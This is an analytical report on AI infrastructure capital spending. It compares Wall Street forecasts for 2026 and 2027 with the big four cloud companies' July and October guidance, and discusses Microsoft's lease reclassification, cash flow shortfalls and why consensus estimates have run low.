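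Both checks gave around $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the United States. These checks are fairly good evidence, especially the trade data, which record equipment that has crossed a border. But the methods aren't fully independent. The profit check includes analysts' forecasts, and all the methods estimate AI spending from growth above an earlier level, so they would all leave out AI projects that replaced ordinary ones. Goldman warned that some of its assumptions were hard to verify, and the methods' estimates differed more for earlier years. On average, they put total AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, more than half of it in 2026.

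Dell'Oro, a market research firm, also reached a total above $1 trillion for 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). But its total covers data-centre spending by all kinds of buyers, including businesses and government-backed clouds, and doesn't separate AI from other computing.

### Why the agreement is weaker than it looks

Nearly every forecaster raised its numbers after April, and by June most expected 2027 spending close to or above $1 trillion. Wood's $800 billion forecast was the main exception and was probably out of date. The agreement among a dozen analysts is weaker evidence than a dozen independent forecasts would be, because they had largely read the same four earnings reports.

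Bank of America's figure for the four largest companies was the midpoint of their plans. TrendForce revised its total because the companies had raised their spending plans. Before February, Chalfin and Pugh's estimates for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were well above the consensus, but the companies' plans still exceeded them. Chalfin and Pugh then raised their total from about $620 billion in January to $750 billion. Although they had doubted the consensus, they moved so far in response to the companies' announcements that their new forecast adds little to what the companies said.

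Some of the totals agree because they repeat essentially the same estimate. In August, J.P. Morgan's wealth business used a consensus of $791 billion, Longport's *US Stocks' Earnings Growth 'Beats Expectations' This Season* gave $793 billion and Goldman Sachs gave $794 billion. These are almost certainly averages of forecasts from much the same analysts, taken on different days.

Averaging the banks' forecasts removes little of the error if the banks tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose six forecasts are each typically wrong by 20%. If their errors are unrelated, the average is typically wrong by about 8%, because the errors partly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about 18%, and the six forecasts are equivalent to 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has published the correlation for capex forecasts, but the record suggests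 that it is high. Goldman Sachs noted that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20%, but spending grew by more than 50% each year. On Vanguard's figures, 20% growth in 2025 would have meant spending of $289 billion, but the companies spent $416 billion.

The analysts had almost no guidance for 2027, so they calculated their totals by applying growth assumptions to a 2026 figure they already shared. Estimates based on suppliers are a partial exception. Before the April results, Lee and Greenbaum used Nvidia's expected sales to estimate AI investment of $1,011 billion in 2027. The exception is only partial because the analysts who forecast Nvidia's sales also look at what its customers plan to spend.

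Goldman's economists also track indicators that don't depend on company guidance, including imports of chip-making equipment into Taiwan and South Korea, surveys of purchasing managers, and GPU rental prices. In August, all of them were near the top of their ranges since 2022. These readings support the direction of the forecasts, at least for the near term, but they can't be used to choose between $920 billion and $1.1 trillion.

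So far the banks have all forecast too little spending. Analysts raised their 2027 estimates by $162 billion during the results season that began in January, according to Wallstreetcn, and Longport reported a further rise from $929 billion to over $1 trillion during the summer results season. Adding to the consensus to correct for this is risky, because analysts who wait for the companies to announce increases will probably also wait for them to announce cuts, and their forecasts will then all be too high.

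## How the forecasts compare with spending since April

The four largest companies have reported results twice since the spring forecasts, in July and October 2026. They will report full-year results in early 2027. Until then, the best way to test a 2026 forecast is to compare it with what the companies spent in the first nine months plus what they plan to spend in the last three.

### The July and October guidance

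| Company | April | July | October | Change in midpoint since April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200 billion | about $220 billion | about $220 billion | +$20 billion |
| Alphabet | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | +$15 billion |
| Meta | $125–145 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | +$5 billion |
| Microsoft | about $190 billion | about $175 billion | about $170 billion | –$20 billion |
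| Total | $695–725 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion | +$20 billion |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up the October plans and got $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft has changed how it counts since April. Under its earlier method, the October midpoint would be $745 billion, which is $35 billion, or 5%, more than the April midpoint. The $725 billion that newspapers reported in April was the top of that month's range.

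Amazon made the largest increase, raising its figure by $20 billion to $220 billion. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that this total also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites, so not all of the increase is for data centres.

### Why Microsoft's figure fell

Three quarters of Microsoft's $20 billion reduction comes from an accounting change. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that from the start of that month it would assume its data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15. This changes how it classifies leases, because American accounting rules generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life, which companies usually take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so the same contract becomes an operating lease, which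 Microsoft does not count in capex.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that the shift between lease types lowered the company's expected investment for 2026 to about $175 billion, and that its expectations were otherwise unchanged. Microsoft will occupy the same buildings and pay the same rent. Its new assumption about how long data centres last isn't unusual, since Amazon assumes its data centres will last thirty years or more.

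Late equipment accounts for the other $5 billion. In July, Hood expected capex of over $50 billion for the third quarter, which already reflected the lease change. The actual figure was $45.2 billion. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), she said outside suppliers had delivered some computing capacity late, and she lowered the plan for the year to about $170 billion for the same reason. Microsoft now expects those deliveries in the first half of 2027. Azure grew 48% in the quarter and customers still wanted more capacity than Microsoft had, so weak demand did not cause the shortfall.

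The accounting change will matter more in 2027. It lowered the 2026 figure by $15 billion over six months, so at the same pace it would lower a full year's figure by $30 billion. Morgan Stanley's spring chart showed Microsoft spending $276 billion in 2027, and the same amount of building might now appear as about $246 billion. The effect could be larger, because Microsoft's $329 billion of leases that had not begun by June will start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 (techstock01, 2026, *Microsoft*, citing the company's annual report). Microsoft forecasts from before July are therefore not comparable with later ones unless they are adjusted for the change.

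### Third-quarter spending and cash flow

The four companies spent about $210 billion in the third quarter, including finance leases, 22% more than in the second quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. Cash spending alone was about $200 billion. 智通财经's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026) reports how the broker China Securities compared that cash spending with what each business brought in. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the cash-flow share is based on cash capex.

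| Company | Capex with leases | Cash capex | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Cash-flow share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 75.9 | 42.4 | –33.5 | 179% |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 51.4 | 42.3 | –9.1 | 121% |
| Meta | 34.9 | 33.9 | 32.8 | –1.2 | 104% |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 39.4 | 58.0 | +18.6 | 68% |
| Total | 210.2 | 200.5 | 175.5 | –25.0 | 114% |

Meta's own measure of free cash flow is slightly lower, at –$2.1 billion, because it also subtracts lease principal repayments. Amazon's shortfall is slightly smaller than Moltzen's $35 billion because it is net of asset sales and incentives.

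Cash capex was 108% higher than a year earlier, while operating cash flow was only 10% higher. Amazon's position has changed fastest. Its free cash flow fell from $1.2 billion over the twelve months to March to –$42.4 billion over the twelve months to September. Yet its operating cash flow for the year to June had risen by a third, to $161.4 billion, according to Amazon (2026).

Alphabet's free cash flow was $6.4 billion below analysts' forecast of –$2.7 billion, even though its capex was $3.7 billion below the $55.1 billion they had expected, 赵 reported. Operating cash flow must therefore have been about $10 billion below forecast. The company blamed part of that shortfall on a European Commission fine and part on inventory for the TPU systems it sells to customers. It won't pay the fine again, and the inventory should turn into revenue, so one quarter with capex at 121% of operating cash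 flow probably overstates the strain. Alphabet still sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes during the quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

### Did capex absorb all of the cash?

In May, Goldman reported a consensus forecast that capex would equal about 100% of the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026. According to China Securities' figures, capex at the four largest was 95% of operating cash flow in the second quarter and 114% in the third, or 105% over the two quarters.

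The gap between the four companies' capex and their operating cash flow will probably widen in the fourth quarter. FactSet's consensus in early November was that they would spend $720.3 billion on capex in 2026, of which they had spent $493.2 billion by September, according to 赵. That leaves $227 billion for the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow is 10% higher than in the third quarter, the companies would be about $34 billion short in the fourth quarter and $51 billion short since April, which is 7% of the year's capex. Any surplus from January to March would reduce that shortfall, and Alphabet alone had a surplus of $10.1 billion. Including Oracle would increase it, since Oracle's capex also exceeded its operating cash flow in its latest reported quarter.

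The May consensus looks right, or a few percentage points too low. UBS was also right about when cash capex would overtake operating cash flow. Its *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade* (2026), published on 30 July, estimated that this would happen in the third quarter, which is also when Epoch AI's trend lines crossed.

However, the average describes none of the companies well. Microsoft kept about a third of its operating cash flow and expects its free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027, while Amazon spent $1.79 for every dollar its business brought in. Fitzgerald put the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62 billion for the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

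### Can the companies meet their plans?

The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, about 71% of the midpoint of their plans. They have to spend very different amounts in the last quarter to meet their guidance. Amazon's nine-month total in this table is an estimate based on its quarterly growth rates.

| Company | Spent, January–September | Left for the fourth quarter | Change from third quarter |
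|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $172 billion | about $48 billion | about –37% |
| Alphabet | $132.0 billion | $63–73 billion | +23% to +42% |
| Meta | $85.8 billion | $49–59 billion | +41% to +70% |
| Microsoft | $118.1 billion | about $52 billion | +15% |

Meta looks likely to fall short of its own capex forecast for the year. Its capex rose 12% in the third quarter, and another 12% rise in the fourth would bring the year's total to about $125 billion, $10 billion below the bottom of the range it had just narrowed. In April, Meta already needed to speed up its spending more than any of the other companies to meet its forecast.

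Amazon, by contrast, would have to spend over a third less in the fourth quarter than in the third to stay at $220 billion, even though it says customers take new capacity almost as fast as it can install it. If it spent the same as in the third quarter, it would finish the year at about $248 billion. But Andy Jassy repeated the $220 billion figure on 29 October, about a month into the fourth quarter, when he must have known a good deal about that quarter's spending. The third quarter may have included some unusually large purchases.

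The two errors would partly cancel. At the midpoints, the four companies have about $222 billion left to spend, only 7% more than they spent in the third quarter, so the total is more plausible than the individual companies' figures. FactSet's figure for the quarter is slightly higher, at $227 billion, even though it appears to leave out Microsoft's finance leases. This suggests that analysts expect Amazon to overshoot.

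### Scoring the 2026 forecasts

The table below compares each forecast with the midpoints of the October guidance for the same companies. It adds back the $15 billion that Microsoft reclassified, because every bank made its forecast before the change. It uses Bank of America's estimates of about $60 billion for Oracle and about $35 billion for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined.

| Forecast | Companies | Forecast for 2026 | Guidance for the same companies | Difference |
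|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | US five | $805 billion | $805 billion | none |
| Bank of America | US five and three Chinese | about $805 billion | $840 billion | –$35 billion |
| Jefferies (Wood) | Probably US five without Oracle | $700 billion | $745 billion | –$45 billion |
| Goldman's consensus, May | US five | $755 billion | $805 billion | –$50 billion |
| JPMorgan | US hyperscalers | $650 billion | $745–805 billion | –$95 to –$155 billion |

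Morgan Stanley's forecast was the most accurate. Its exact match with the guidance total is luck, because Oracle could plausibly spend anything from $51 billion to $81 billion, which would put the total between $796 billion and $826 billion. But only Morgan Stanley clearly expected Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to exceed the plans they had just announced. By October, the midpoints of those plans had risen by $40 billion, more than the $27 billion the bank had allowed for.

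Bank of America used the midpoints of the April guidance, so its forecast fell short by exactly the amount the companies later added. The same is largely true of Wood's figure.

The consensus forecast may have been more accurate than the table suggests. If its $755 billion left out Microsoft's finance leases, it should be compared with cash spending. FactSet's $720 billion for the four companies plus $60 billion for Oracle makes $780 billion, which narrows the gap to $25 billion. JPMorgan's figure was probably out of date when the bank published it.

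Every version of the guidance totals less than the $900 billion at the top of the range CNBC reported. Even with the three Chinese companies included, the total is $60 billion lower.

These gaps are much smaller than in earlier years. Every forecast made around the April results, except JPMorgan's, is within about 7% of current plans. By then, a third of the year had passed and the companies had published their plans, so forecasters only had to predict how much those plans would change.

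### What is known about 2027

The companies have described their 2027 spending without giving figures. Alphabet still expects capex to "increase significantly", and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Microsoft, which plans by fiscal year, expects its spending to accelerate between January and June, partly because the delayed deliveries will arrive then. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars, which would be 37% more than the midpoint of their October plans.

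By late September, the consensus for the five companies had risen to $1.1 trillion. Goldman had raised its forecast to $1.2 trillion, and Jefferies had raised its to $870 billion. Morgan Stanley had also raised its forecast to $1.2 trillion before it widened its count.

The fourth-quarter plans are a rough check on these totals. If the four companies spend $222 billion and Oracle $15 billion, the five will end 2026 at a rate of about $237 billion a quarter. Spending at that rate throughout 2027 would total $948 billion, more than the June consensus of $920 billion. Reaching $1.1 trillion would take growth of about 6% a quarter, and $1.2 trillion about 10%. Spending by the four grew 22% in the third quarter of 2026.

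This makes the forecasts look modest, but a single quarter is an unreliable basis for judging them. Microsoft's capital spending dipped at the start of 2026, and the calculation assumes a level of fourth-quarter spending that Meta in particular may not reach.

Orders still support growth in spending. The cloud backlogs that Microsoft, Google and Amazon reported in October total $1.82 trillion, about 8% more than three months earlier, though Microsoft's was flat. Alphabet also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments that it can't easily cancel. But the backlogs are growing more slowly than the spending, and if that continues, the companies will be building capacity for customers who haven't yet signed contracts.

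### Why the consensus has been too low

In both 2024 and 2025, the consensus forecast twelve months earlier implied that the companies' spending would grow about 20%. It grew more than 50%, so they spent at least 25% more than predicted. Early forecasts for 2026 were also low. According to Goldman Sachs, analysts in December 2025 expected growth in the hyperscalers' spending to slow from 75% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, spending by the four largest companies grew 84%.

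Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) compared analysts' fiscal 2027 estimates with the first ones they had published for that year. By August, the estimates had risen by an average of 183% across the five companies, compared with a usual revision of 33% over the past decade.

| Company | Rise in fiscal 2027 capex estimate |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% |
| Oracle | 262% |
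| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |

Alphabet's estimate went from $82 billion to $301 billion, a number the company has not given. Microsoft's smaller rise may partly reflect the lease change, which lowers its reported capex. The average also gives Oracle the same weight as Amazon, although Oracle spends far less.

The 183% increase probably reflects several ordinary mistakes rather than one very large one. Analysts usually publish their first estimates years in advance, and each year's estimate builds on the one before. If, four years in a row, spending comes in 30% above the level projected from the previous year, it will end up 186% above the original forecast.

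Much of the lag comes from analysts following company guidance. Just before Alphabet's July results, the consensus forecast for its 2026 capex was $187.8 billion, according to S&P Global (2026), within the company's guidance of $180–190 billion. Alphabet then raised its guidance to $195–205 billion.

Analysts reasonably stay close to a company's guidance, because the company knows its own orders and construction schedules, and few outsiders have the evidence to justify a much higher forecast. This approach fails only when the guidance itself is too low, and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have all raised theirs during 2026. Part of what looks like timid forecasting on Wall Street therefore comes from the companies underestimating their own needs.

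Analysts also failed to foresee the rise in memory prices, which Microsoft was still citing in October. Such an error is weak evidence about demand and could reverse if memory became cheaper.

### Why past errors do not make the forecasts too low now

Dow Jones reported that Beth Kindig of the research firm I/O Fund called the first estimates for 2026 "laughably low", and in August thought that projections for 2027 were "still too low". Her criticism of the 2026 estimates is fair, but it doesn't show that the 2027 projections are too low, though they may turn out to be.

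Analysts used to begin each year expecting growth of about 20%, but a consensus of $1.1 trillion for 2027 implies growth of nearly 40% on current plans. If they have already learned from their errors, adjusting their forecasts further would correct for the same errors twice.

When the companies surprised analysts in 2024 and 2025, they also had enough cash to raise a spending plan by $20 billion and still have money left over. Capex now exceeds operating cash flow at three of the four, so another increase means more borrowing or new shares. Investors have also become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% after its October results, and Amazon's fell 7% in after-hours trading.

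Some of the latest forecasts have been too high rather than too low. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent less than analysts expected, and Microsoft spent less than it had predicted in July. Microsoft had the money and customers to spend what it planned, but equipment was late. Its $5 billion of delayed spending has moved into 2027, which makes a high total for that year slightly more likely. If deliveries keep slipping, though, 2027 spending could fall below forecast even if demand stays as strong as it is now.

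The record is also short. Two or three years of errors in the same direction, all during one boom, are close to a single observation. They show that analysts were slow to recognise an acceleration, but the record includes no year in which spending slowed. In July, UBS still expected more growth in 2027 but saw a greater risk that pressure on cash flow would bring AI spending in 2028 below the 2027 level.
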